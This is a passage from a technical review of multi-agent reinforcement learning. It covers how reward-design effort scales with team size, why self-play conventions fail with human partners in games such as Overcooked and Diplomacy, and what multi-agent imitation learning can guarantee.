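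- On one track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, a further penalty applied to contact that was more likely to be the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

In the race, the agents received two collision infractions and one warning, while the human drivers received one infraction. The humans had the higher team score, but the agents won a rematch in October after further improvements.

The agents behaved better partly because of the new reward and partly because they had become better at driving near other cars, so a penalty for any contact no longer made them avoid opponents altogether. The choice of training opponents also mattered. Agents that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that practised against aggressive drivers kept away from other cars and were not very competitive. The team therefore selected the training opponents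 by hand, which is also design effort, although it would not appear in the reward code.

Most of the work on the reward came from having opponents, rather than from their number. The penalties applied to contact with any car, so the team did not need separate penalties for each of the up to seven opponents in a race. However, the network's inputs only had space for seven cars ahead and seven behind, so the team would have had to change the inputs for a larger race even if the reward stayed the same.

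### Does the human work grow with the number of agents?

Su and colleagues argue that reward design is intractable for many agents because the number of joint actions grows exponentially. With five actions each, two agents have 25 possible combinations and ten have nearly 10 million. This makes it harder for agents to find a good combination, but a designer rarely has to score each one separately. For example, a reward can be based on the number of dishes in the tub, regardless of which robots put them there.

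Their argument is stronger on credit and changing behaviour. The kitchen experiment supports their point that credit is hard to divide correctly, and Sony's agents behaved differently depending on the opponents they had trained against. But these examples show only that reward design is difficult with several agents, not that the effort keeps rising with every agent added.

Su and colleagues propose an experiment to test the stronger claim. They would compare hand-written rewards with rewards written by language models in teams of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 agents, retuning some of the hand-written rewards for each team size and keeping others fixed. They would record the human time per additional agent, the number of reward terms and the number of adjustable parameters. They expect the effort for hand-written rewards to grow at least in proportion to the number of agents, and the effort for a fixed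 instruction to a language model to stay constant. They have not run the experiment, and nobody else appears to have published such a measurement since.

Two later studies instead test whether a single reward can serve teams of different sizes. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, trained teams of 8, 16 and 32 agents to reach a series of goals on a crowded grid without blocking each other. The original design gave each agent a small reward for every step along a planned path. To make the reward sparse, the researchers withheld these small rewards and delivered their sum every 20 steps.

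Their method, also called ARMS, learns a dense reward from the sparse one. It repeatedly takes two short recordings of an agent's behaviour, checks which earned more of the sparse reward, and trains a neural network to rank them the same way. All the agents share one network. Abboud and Gal prove that, in a game without randomness, replacing the original reward with a learned one leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged if both rewards rank all of an agent's possible trajectories in exactly the same order. Training pushes the network towards that condition but doesn't guarantee it.

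The table gives their results for one of the two learning algorithms they tested. The first three rows show how much of the original path reward the agents collected during training, with little exploration. The last two rows show how many goals the whole team reached in a 256-step test episode.

| Measure | 8 agents | 16 agents | 32 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path reward, no shaping | 1,115 | 1,213 | 1,023 |
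| Path reward, hand-written distance potential | 1,414 | 1,307 | 1,077 |
| Path reward, ARMS | 2,117 | 2,156 | 2,072 |
| Goals reached, ARMS with little exploration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Goals reached, ARMS with more exploration | 9 | 8 | 30 |

ARMS scored about twice as high on the path reward as training without shaping at every team size. But with little exploration, its agents hardly ever reached a goal, a failure that the path reward alone would not have shown. They moved back and forth, earning the reward for a step along the path about half the time, much as the bicycle agent had earned rewards by riding in circles. Increasing the exploration setting from 0.023 to 0.35 helped, although agents in teams of 8 still reached only about one goal each.

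In the same study, agents without shaping collided 1.4 times per time step in teams of 8 and 7.8 times in teams of 32, on maps they had not trained on. Collisions rose 5.7-fold while the number of agents rose 4-fold, so a fixed penalty per collision would have reduced each agent's reward more in the larger team. The increase in collisions was still much smaller than the almost 18-fold increase in the number of pairs. With ARMS, teams of 32 had 4.3 collisions per step, about 4 times as many as teams of 8.

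*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) is the closest test of a reusable reward. A language model developed one reward program for simulated battles, using teams of 5 and 8 units. Urgun then froze the program and used it to train new teams of 10. These teams won 96.1% of battles against 11 enemies, compared with 27.3% for teams trained on the game's built-in reward, which gives points for damaging enemies as well as for winning. In battles between two teams of 10 with random unit types, the win rates were 83.6% with the frozen program and 74.6% with the built-in reward. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

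During development, agents trained on one draft of the reward won 22 of 256 battles with 5 units against 6. The language model then removed penalties tied to individual units' survival, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised several other terms. Agents trained on the next version won 238 of 256. With so many changes, the improvement can't be attributed to the shared reward alone.

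Ignoring survival can also fail. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) trained teams of three soldiers with a bonus for damage dealt, which placed no value on staying alive. The teams won about half their battles, even when the researchers combined the bonus with the reward for winning. The researchers also trained separate policies for the bonus and for winning, plus a controller that chose between them and was rewarded only for wins. With this method, the teams won almost every time, and the researchers did not have to find the right weight for the bonus.

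Urgun's result is evidence that a dense reward can work unchanged for a larger team. But the increase in size was small, the program came from a single search, and Urgun had already looked at one of the two test scenarios in pilot experiments. The search took 155 calls to the language model, but Urgun did not measure human working time or compare the program with rewards that people had retuned for each team size. Su and colleagues' prediction about the effort of writing rewards by hand therefore remains untested.

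## When are a game's own rules enough as a reward?

A designer who rewards only winning doesn't have to weigh bonuses against each other or divide partial credit. OpenAI's win-only agent learned Dota 2 this way, though slowly. The final score is usually enough to specify good play against a single opponent. With partners or several rivals, different strategies can all earn the top score and still fail when players using them are put in the same game.

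### One opponent, one value

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be player 1's average score, so that player 2's is $-u$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if players may randomise among their moves,

$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1, \pi_2) = v$$

The left side is the highest score player 1 can guarantee against an opponent who knows its policy and responds perfectly. The middle is the lowest score player 2 can hold player 1 to when player 1 knows player 2's policy and responds perfectly. Since the two are equal, the game has a single value $v$, and an equilibrium policy earns player 1 at least $v$ against any opponent.

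In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random a third of the time earns 0 on average against every opponent. This policy avoids losing on average, but it doesn't always earn the highest possible score. Against somebody who always plays rock, it still averages 0, although playing paper would win every round.

Self-play suits such games because a copy of the agent earns reward by exploiting the agent's weaknesses, which pushes the agent to fix them. Simple self-play can still cycle between strategies, which is why AlphaStar trained in a league of agents. Methods proven to converge typically average over many past policies.

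*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, the best-known success, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. People supplied the rules, and the only reward was the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before each move, AlphaZero searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggested moves and estimated the outcome. Training then adjusted the network to predict the game's result and the moves the search favored.

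*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recounts AlphaGo's 4–1 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had started from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned without them and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

### Two conventions that don't mix

Suppose two robots carry dishes along a narrow passage and meet in the middle. Each can step to its own left or its own right. They pass if they choose the same side and collide if they don't:

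| | Partner steps left | Partner steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot steps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Robot steps right** | 0 | 1 |

Always stepping left is optimal if the partner does the same, and so is always stepping right. A pair that trains together will settle on one side and score 1. But if half of all training runs settle on each side, two robots from separate runs score only 0.5 on average. If a delivery involves five independent choices like this one, robots from separate runs agree on all five only once in 32 deliveries. More training doesn't help, because each robot already earns the maximum with its own partner.

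The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of solution a convention, which *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) summarises as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. Two-player zero-sum games do not have this coordination problem. If two separate training runs each reach an equilibrium, player 1's policy from one run guarantees player 1 at least $v$, and player 2's policy from the other run holds player 1 to at most $v$. Player 1 therefore scores exactly $v$ when the two policies are paired, even though they were not trained together.

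A partner's mistakes also matter more than an opponent's. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a branch that guarantees 3 points, and a human error raises the agent's score to 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a branch worth 8 points if both play well, and a human error lowers the score to 1.

The guarantee also fails with three players, even if the total number of points is fixed. In one such game, each player names one of the others. If two name each other, they split 3 points and the third gets nothing. Otherwise everyone gets 1. No policy can guarantee a player an equal share, because the other two can name each other. A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing policy alone, so a player can still lose points when the other two change together.

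### Self-play agents in a human's kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested how an agent's training partners affect its cooperation with humans in *Overcooked*. They split their recordings of human players in half and cloned a policy from each half. One clone served as a training partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar human at test time. They compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of other learning agents, and agents trained to cooperate with the first clone.

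The self-play and population agents scored extremely well with partners like themselves but much worse with the stand-in human, where they struggled even to match a plain clone in the same position. Some of the drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker cook. But an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored far higher alongside it, so weak cooking doesn't explain all of it. The agent trained with the other clone came closer to that score than the self-play and population agents did.

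The researchers then recruited 60 people and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a clone did better than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the stand-in could not do.

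One of these habits closely resembles the choice in the passage. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a self-play agent usually relied on both cooks moving in one fixed direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the job. People used both directions, so the two cooks kept colliding until the human gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the human filled the bottom one.

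Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that clones behave more randomly than trained agents and so expose their partners to more situations. The human data would then matter only as a source of variety. They thought this unlikely because the population agents should then also have been more robust, but those agents failed in much the same way. But they allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

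### Variety without human data

Several later methods supply that variety. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes one of them, Fictitious Co-Play, which trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of them throughout training. A new agent then learns to work with all of these copies, including the unskilled early ones.

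A population of partners can still lack preferences that people have. In one *Overcooked* kitchen, onion soup earns points with fewer moves than tomato soup, so every self-play partner makes onion soup. A person may prefer tomato soup, and *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* shows a Fictitious Co-Play agent spoiling such a person's plan. The agent has learned different ways to make the highest-scoring soup, but the score doesn't reflect the person's taste.

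Another approach, called other-play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. This avoids a bad mismatch between their conventions but may leave them with no way to agree. In the passage, left and right are interchangeable, so a robot with no other cue can only choose at random, for an average of 0.5. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds a cue by letting agents tell what their partner is attending to, so they can agree on a choice during the encounter.

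Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the surroundings. In one of their tests, two agents on a grid with two goals earn a reward only if they both reach the same goal. Self-play with many different goal positions taught agents to handle new positions but did not stop them from forming conventions. With new partners in new layouts, these agents scored about half as much as agents also trained with varied partners.

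Zhang and colleagues trained six partners for *Overcooked* by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with these partners, also in random kitchens, and had it predict what would happen next, which depends partly on the partner's action. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, this agent earned more reward than five alternatives, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

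This supports the idea that variety can provide much of the benefit of human data. But none of the six agents had trained with models that imitate humans, so the study does not show whether variety works better than Carroll and colleagues' method.

People can also tell the agent which convention to use when the game's score doesn't determine one. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Agents that trained together have used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable, which a human partner would not guess. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language-model coding agents a plain-language description of the conventions that human players use. The agents wrote their policies as code and refined them through self-play, with the game's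 score still as the reward. When paired with Will-Hanabi, a separately built Hanabi program, they performed better than earlier methods.

### Diplomacy for two and for seven

The board game Diplomacy allows a more direct test of the minimax argument because it has versions for different numbers of players. In the full game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. In a draw, each player's score is the square of its centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. All players move at once. A unit can support another player's attack, but the order must match that attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

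Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human games or reward shaping. In the two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. Its play was superhuman but not an equilibrium, since agents trained specifically to beat it won 86% to 90% of their games, depending on how much DORA searched for additional moves. The minimax guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, and a strong agent can still be some distance from one.

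The seven-player results looked very different. An agent that plays as well as its six opponents should average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent built from human games.

| One agent | Six opponents | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

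The last two rows are the best evidence of clashing conventions. The two versions differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Weak play alone cannot explain the scores in the table, since DORA was almost unbeatable when it held six of the seven seats. An agent that began from human play and kept using a human-trained network to suggest moves during training scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA.

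A follow-up project kept human play in the objective throughout training. The method, piKL, gives player $i$ the utility

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, $\tau_i$ is a policy cloned from human games, and the second term is a KL penalty on departures from it. If $Q(a)$ is the expected score for action $a$, the best compromise chooses actions with probability

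$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold move is worth 0.05 more. The agent plays the bold move about 15% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, and about 94% of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$. If the two moves are equally good, the agent copies the human frequencies whatever $\lambda$ is. The penalty therefore has the most influence where different conventions score about equally well, and less where one move is clearly better.

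*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that a piKL agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human moves as accurately as the clone and scored much higher. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then built the penalty into self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. It models the other players with a range of $\lambda$ values to cover more and less human-like play. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with a very small $\lambda$, so it plays for points against opponents it models as human-like.

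The researchers entered four agents, including DORA and two versions of Diplodocus, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who did not know which player was the agent. The better version of Diplodocus scored 27% on average and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard errors were 4 and 3 percentage points, so the gap between the two agents is fairly clear, but Diplodocus's lead over the best humans is not.

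Starting from human play was not enough. In a separate test against a mixed group of agents, an agent that started as a human clone and then trained by unrestricted self-play averaged 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. AlphaStar had also gained much more from a continuing KL penalty than from its cloned starting point. In StarCraft, however, the main difficulty was discovering good strategies, whereas in Diplomacy self-play found a strong strategy that did not suit the people it played with.

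### Larger teams with the same goal

Adding teammates does not necessarily create this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that Dota 2 has ten heroes but is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game when teammates share all their information. Each team then acts as a single player. Teammates who train together can use any convention they like, as long as they also play together.

Hide-and-seek is a simple example. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated area with movable boxes and ramps. At each time step after a preparation period, every hider received 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only addition to this scoring was a 10-point penalty for leaving the play area.

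No reward depended on using boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to jump in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders were locking the ramps away first. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too. Each successful strategy created a new problem for the other team, so the designers did not have to write increasingly hard tasks. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider, without a separate reward for dividing the work.

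In Capture the Flag, the final result alone was not enough of a reward. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained pairs of agents to take the other team's flag and bring it home. Agents rewarded only according to whether they won, drew or lost learned nothing. Agents that also received the game's standard points for events such as picking up a flag did learn, but they stopped improving before they reached the level of strong human players.

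The researchers kept winning as the goal but let each agent's intermediate rewards evolve. They trained 30 agents together, each with its own weights for 13 scoring events. If an agent's estimated chance of beating another fell below 70%, it copied the other agent's network and reward weights, and the program randomly changed some of the copied weights by 20%. Early in training, agents heavily weighted picking up the enemy flag. Later, the weight for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them score both doubled. With a fixed dense reward, a designer would have to notice that the early weights had become unhelpful and change them by hand.

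On unfamiliar maps, pairs of these agents captured 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. They also cooperated with new teammates, including people, which seems to contradict the *Overcooked* results. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agents' individual skill may explain this success, because in such games one excellent player can help a team without coordinating closely. Jaderberg and colleagues' agents had also trained with a changing set of teammates.

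Simulated football needed more preparation because the players first had to learn to run. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, gave each player a body with 56 controllable joint movements. They trained controllers to imitate human motion-capture recordings, then compressed those controllers into one network for natural movement. The players next practised four drills that taught skills such as dribbling and shooting. Finally, they played two against two. Both teammates received a reward when their side scored, and a penalty kept their behaviour near the skills from the drills. The players progressed from chasing the ball individually to passing and moving into space.

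### Where the human effort went

None of these studies reported its designers' hours, but the extra work is visible in other parts of the projects. In hide-and-seek, much of it went into the simulator. With randomly placed walls, agents reached all six stages of strategy, even with one player on each side. Without walls, they reached four stages in games with mixed team sizes and only two in one-against-one games. Choices that seemed minor, such as who could unlock a box, greatly changed how much practice the agents needed.

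The simulator also caused specification errors. Agents could ride on a box only because they could push themselves along without touching the ground. In another version, Baker and colleagues rewarded seekers for collecting food and hiders for preventing it, expecting the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders fully satisfied the reward by pushing the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move and walling them in.

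For Capture the Flag, the researchers built a population of agents and a generator that produced a new map for every game. Even with this variety, the agents had weaknesses. Two professional game testers won only 25% of their games on changing maps, but after six hours on one fixed, complex map, they had learned the agents' preferred routes and could win consistently. In football, people supplied the motion recordings and designed the drills.

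Larger teams did not always require more of this work. Jaderberg and colleagues' agents trained in pairs but could play in teams of other sizes, and Baker and colleagues' hiders coped with teams slightly larger than those they had trained in. Diplomacy was harder to extend to more players because the additional players were rivals and possible allies with their own habits. The scoring rule could stay the same for seven players, but the agent that played best with people needed records of human games, unlike the two-player agent.

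## Do demonstrations still work with more agents?

The best Diplomacy agent could learn from records of complete games that included every player's moves. Most teams of robots have no such records, so somebody has to record the robots working together.

### What a recording has to cover

A demonstration lists states and actions, and for a team it has to include every agent's action at each step. If each agent can choose between $a$ actions, $n$ agents have $a^n$ joint actions, or 3,125 for five agents with five actions each. A policy that picks the whole team's action at once has to learn a probability for every combination.

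Cloning each agent separately avoids this problem. Five policies with five actions each need only 25 probabilities per state. This loses no information if the demonstrators chose their actions independently once they had seen the state, as players in a Nash equilibrium do. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues rely on this independence in *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) to keep the data requirement from growing exponentially with the number of agents.

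Cloning each agent separately fails if the demonstrators coordinated through something the recordings leave out. Suppose two people steer robots past each other in a narrow passage and agree on a side with a nod. Both robots step left in half of the recordings and right in the other half. Each clone learns to step left half the time, so two clones collide half the time they meet, although the people never collided. Adding the nod to the recorded state would fix this.

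The number of possible states also multiplies with each added agent, and cloning agents separately does not prevent this. If a robot can stand in ten places, two robots have 100 arrangements and five have 100,000. Each robot has to act correctly in any arrangement that comes up, so training requires either recordings of those arrangements or a network that generalises well from similar ones.

Mistakes also become more frequent as agents are added. If each clone independently makes an error on 1% of steps, at least one of two clones does so on 2% of steps, and at least one of five on 4.9%. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) guarantees that no agent in a cloned team loses more than $n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ compared with the demonstrators, where $n$ is the number of agents and $\epsilon$ is the error of the worst clone. Growth in proportion to $n$ is manageable,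 but the guarantee assumes that every agent keeps following its cloned policy.

### A perfect copy that is easy to exploit

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when an agent stops following learned recommendations. Its running example is a navigation app that learns from past recommendations how to route a group of drivers. Some drivers follow the app's advice, but a driver in a hurry may ignore it.

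Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s return when everybody follows policy $\sigma$, and let $\sigma_E$ be the expert's policy. The value gap is the most that any agent loses when the learned policy replaces the expert's:

$$\max_i \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

The regret of a policy is the most that any one agent could gain by deviating while the others continue to follow it:

$$\mathcal{R}(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big[J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

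Here $\phi_i$ is a way for agent $i$ to deviate. The regret gap is $\mathcal{R}(\sigma) - \mathcal{R}(\sigma_E)$.

A learned policy can have no value gap and a large regret gap. Suppose a guard protects a warehouse for a night of ten time steps. An intruder can stay away and score 0 points, or break in. A good guard catches the intruder immediately, and the intruder loses 5 points. Intruders who know this stay away, so every recording shows a guard sitting at a desk and no break-in.

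A clone can reproduce these recordings perfectly. But the recordings contain no break-ins, so the clone may still sit at the desk during a break-in while the intruder takes an item worth 1 point at every step. The table shows the intruder's points.

| | Intruder stays away | Intruder breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| Expert guard | 0 | −5 |
| Cloned guard | 0 | 10 |

If the guard's points are the opposite of the intruder's, both players score 0 on a quiet night with either guard, so the value gap is 0. Nobody can gain by deviating when the expert is on guard, so the expert's regret is 0. The clone's regret is 10, because the intruder can gain 10 points by breaking in when the clone is on guard. Recording another thousand quiet nights would not reduce the regret gap, and making the night twice as long would double it.

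Tang and colleagues prove the general result with a game in which the learner matches the expert exactly in every state the expert visits, but its regret gap still grows in proportion to the game's length. Closing the value gap, however, is no harder than with one agent, since cloning the joint policy has the same $\epsilon T^2$ bound as cloning a single demonstrator.

Which gap matters depends on who controls the agents. If one owner runs all the robots at the dinner table, none will try to exploit the others, and a small value gap is enough. Drivers, traders and opponents in a game can choose their own actions, so the regret gap matters too.

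### How much data does an equilibrium take?

If the expert plays an equilibrium, its regret is zero, and a learner that closes the regret gap has also found an equilibrium. Tang and colleagues show two ways to close the gap. The first requires recordings that cover every state. If the rarest state makes up a fraction $\beta$ of the recorded steps, the bound on the regret gap for cloning contains a factor of $1/\beta$, which is 1,000 when that state appears once in a thousand steps. The MALICE algorithm removes this factor by giving more weight to the recorded states that a deviating agent would reach, but those states still have to appear in the data.

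The other way is to ask the expert what to do after a deviation, as DAgger does after a clone's mistake. Tang and colleagues' algorithm for this, BLADES, does not need full coverage. But both of their algorithms work through every possible deviation, and with just two actions in each of 20 states, one player already has about a million policies to switch to.

Freihaut and colleagues made the first estimate of how many recordings cloning needs. For each state, they divide how often a player exploiting the clone would visit it by how often it appears in the recordings. The error is at most proportional to the largest of these ratios divided by the square root of the number of recordings, so halving this bound takes four times as many recordings. If the exploiting player can reach a state that never appears in the recordings, the ratio is infinite. They construct a game of this kind in which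 no method that uses only recordings can find an equilibrium, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

Their result left open whether it is enough to cover the states that a sensible opponent of the expert would reach. The guard's recordings meet this condition, because no sensible intruder breaks in while the expert is on duty, but breaking in becomes sensible once the clone takes over. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) proves that this coverage is not enough, using a game with three states. The first player can move to a harmless state or to one where the two play a guessing game that favours the second player. The expert never chooses the guessing game, so the recordings do not show how the second player should play it. A first player who does choose it can exploit a clone of the second.

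The recordings must therefore cover the deviations that would benefit an agent against any policy the learner might adopt. The same paper proves that cloning already has the best possible dependence on the desired accuracy, so processing the same recordings more cleverly cannot remove the need for coverage.

Demonstrations can still work with more agents if the expert answers questions during training. The paper's algorithm, MAIL-WARM, lets one player explore as much of the game as possible while the expert plays the other side, and records the expert's replies. It then swaps the roles and clones both players from the recordings. To halve the error, it needs about four times as many answers, compared with 256 times for an earlier method by the same researchers. On a three-by-three grid where two players race to a goal, MAIL-WARM's policies became steadily harder to exploit as the expert answered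 more questions, while policies trained by cloning alone remained exploitable however much data they had.

Cloning can still succeed if the network treats unseen states like similar ones from the recordings. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same grid in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, using three ways of describing a state. With a separate entry for each state, or with hand-made features based on relative positions, cloning fitted the recordings perfectly but remained exploitable. With features from a linear neural network, it approached an equilibrium. Cloning may therefore also require design effort, to find good features.

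Another experiment used Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win. One first player learned by cloning a perfect solver's games, and another learned through an interactive method that could query the solver for moves. Their opponents included one trained to exploit the learned policy and solvers with different amounts of noise.

| Opponent | Wins, cloning | Wins, interactive method |
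|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the policy | 0% | 21% |
| Strongest noisy solver | 0% | 32% |
| Middle noisy solver | 21% | 81% |
| Weakest noisy solver | 54% | 97% |

The clone had learned from a solver that never loses, but it won only about half its games against the weakest opponent. Weak opponents make moves that lead to positions missing from the solver's games, so the clone can fail even when its opponent isn't looking for weaknesses.

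Games are easier when every demonstrator plays a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other players do. Bergerault and colleagues prove that a cloned team's regret is then at most $2n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Going from four agents to five raises this limit by a quarter, so each clone's error has to fall by a fifth to keep the same guarantee. The warehouse does not meet this condition, because staying away is best for the intruder only if the guard would respond to a break-in.

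Theorists can also remove the number of agents from the problem by studying a mean-field game, in which each agent responds to how a very large population is distributed. Even there, matching the experts' performance is easier than recovering their equilibrium. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) gives a bound on cloning's exploitability that grows exponentially with the length of the game. It grows only polynomially if the designer measures imitation error differently.

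### Recording one robot at a time

Even when nobody will exploit the team, recording demonstrations can be hard because one person cannot steer several robots well at once. In *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025), one person steers each robot in turn while the others run their current cloned policies. After each set of turns, every robot trains on the recordings of its own actions.

Mattson and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with teams of two or three robots, using a program as the demonstrator. The clones did at least as well as clones of an expert that controlled the whole team at once. The researchers attribute this to the teammates' early mistakes, which forced the demonstrator to show how to recover. The expert's smooth joint demonstrations contained few such recoveries. With human demonstrators and physical robots, the method outperformed cloning from joint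 control by factors of 3.25 and 5.9 on two tasks.

A person still has to record demonstrations for every robot. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, say this takes 30 to 50 demonstrations per robot. They reduce the dependence on good demonstrations by adding a known team reward. During training, each robot gets one candidate action from a policy cloned from its demonstrations and one from a policy that learns from the reward. A network that estimates returns then selects among the combinations, of which there are eight for three robots and 32 for five.

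In one task, three robots had to lift a package on a beam without dropping it. The demonstrator succeeded 37% of the time, and robots trained only to copy it succeeded 29% of the time. Robots trained with both the demonstrations and the team reward reached 42%, while the other methods compared almost never succeeded. The team reward was just 1 point for reaching the goal, so the demonstrations made a very simple reward usable.

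### PegMARL

In *Beyond Joint Demonstrations*, Yu, Mishra and colleagues (2024) go further and have one agent, or one agent of each type, demonstrate its own part of the task alone. Their method, PegMARL, uses these "personalised demonstrations". They argue that joint demonstrations do not scale, because they require one user per agent and must be collected again whenever the team changes.

Such recordings can conflict. Two robots that each learned to take the shortest path may meet in the middle of it. PegMARL therefore treats the recordings as hints, and gives agent $i$ the reward

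$$\hat r_i = r - \eta\, \bar D_i(s_i, a_i, s_i')\, \log\big(1 - D_i(s_i, a_i)\big)$$

The first term, $r$, is the task's own reward, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the hints. $D_i$ and $\bar D_i$ are classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1. $D_i$ estimates whether an action looks like one from the demonstrations, and $\bar D_i$ estimates whether it had the same effect. Suppose a robot moves forward as in its recording, with $D_i$ at 0.9 and $\eta$ at 1. If the way is clear and $\bar D_i$ is 0.9, the bonus is about 2.1. If a teammate blocks the way and $\bar D_i$ falls to 0.1, the bonus is about 0.23, so the robot has less incentive to keep pushing.

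The researchers tested PegMARL on these tasks:

- In three versions of a grid world with increasing numbers of agents, each agent had to reach the opposite corner without colliding or stepping into lava.
- In another grid world, one agent had to hold a door open for a second. In the harder version, it then had to move out of the second agent's way.
- In a continuous space, agents had to go around a wall and occupy two landmarks.
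- In *StarCraft* battles, teams of five fought six enemies and teams of three fought four. Here the researchers used joint demonstrations, with win rates of about 30%.

PegMARL learned well in all three lava versions, even from demonstrations that earned about half the best reward. Standard reinforcement learning without demonstrations failed in all three. A version of PegMARL without $\bar D_i$, the part that filters out misleading hints, learned more slowly as the number of agents grew, which suggests that this filtering matters more in larger teams. In the five-against-six battles, that version almost never won when the demonstrations came from agents that had not trained together. PegMARL did about as well with those demonstrations as with ones from agents that had trained together.

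PegMARL agents still need the environment's reward to learn cooperation. In the lava world, that reward was negative for collisions and positive for reaching the goals. An imitation method without this reward performed worst there because agents that copied their solo recordings kept colliding. The method also failed the easier door task, since the recordings did not explicitly show the first agent waiting on its square. Yu and colleagues expect difficulties with tasks that require constant cooperation, such as carrying an object together, because robots can learn little about them from a recording of one robot alone.

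The demonstrations also required somebody to specify rewards, because they came from agents that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning in simplified, single-agent versions of each task. A person could record demonstrations instead, but the experiments do not show how long that would take.

### Inferring a reward for each agent

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the rewards behind joint behaviour, so that a new team can train on them. A common assumption is that the demonstrators play an equilibrium, meaning each agent's behaviour is a best response to the others'. This assumption fails if a demonstrator could do better by changing policy. For example, if a robot always waits at a doorway because its operator has not noticed that the others give way, the method may assign the robot a reward for waiting.

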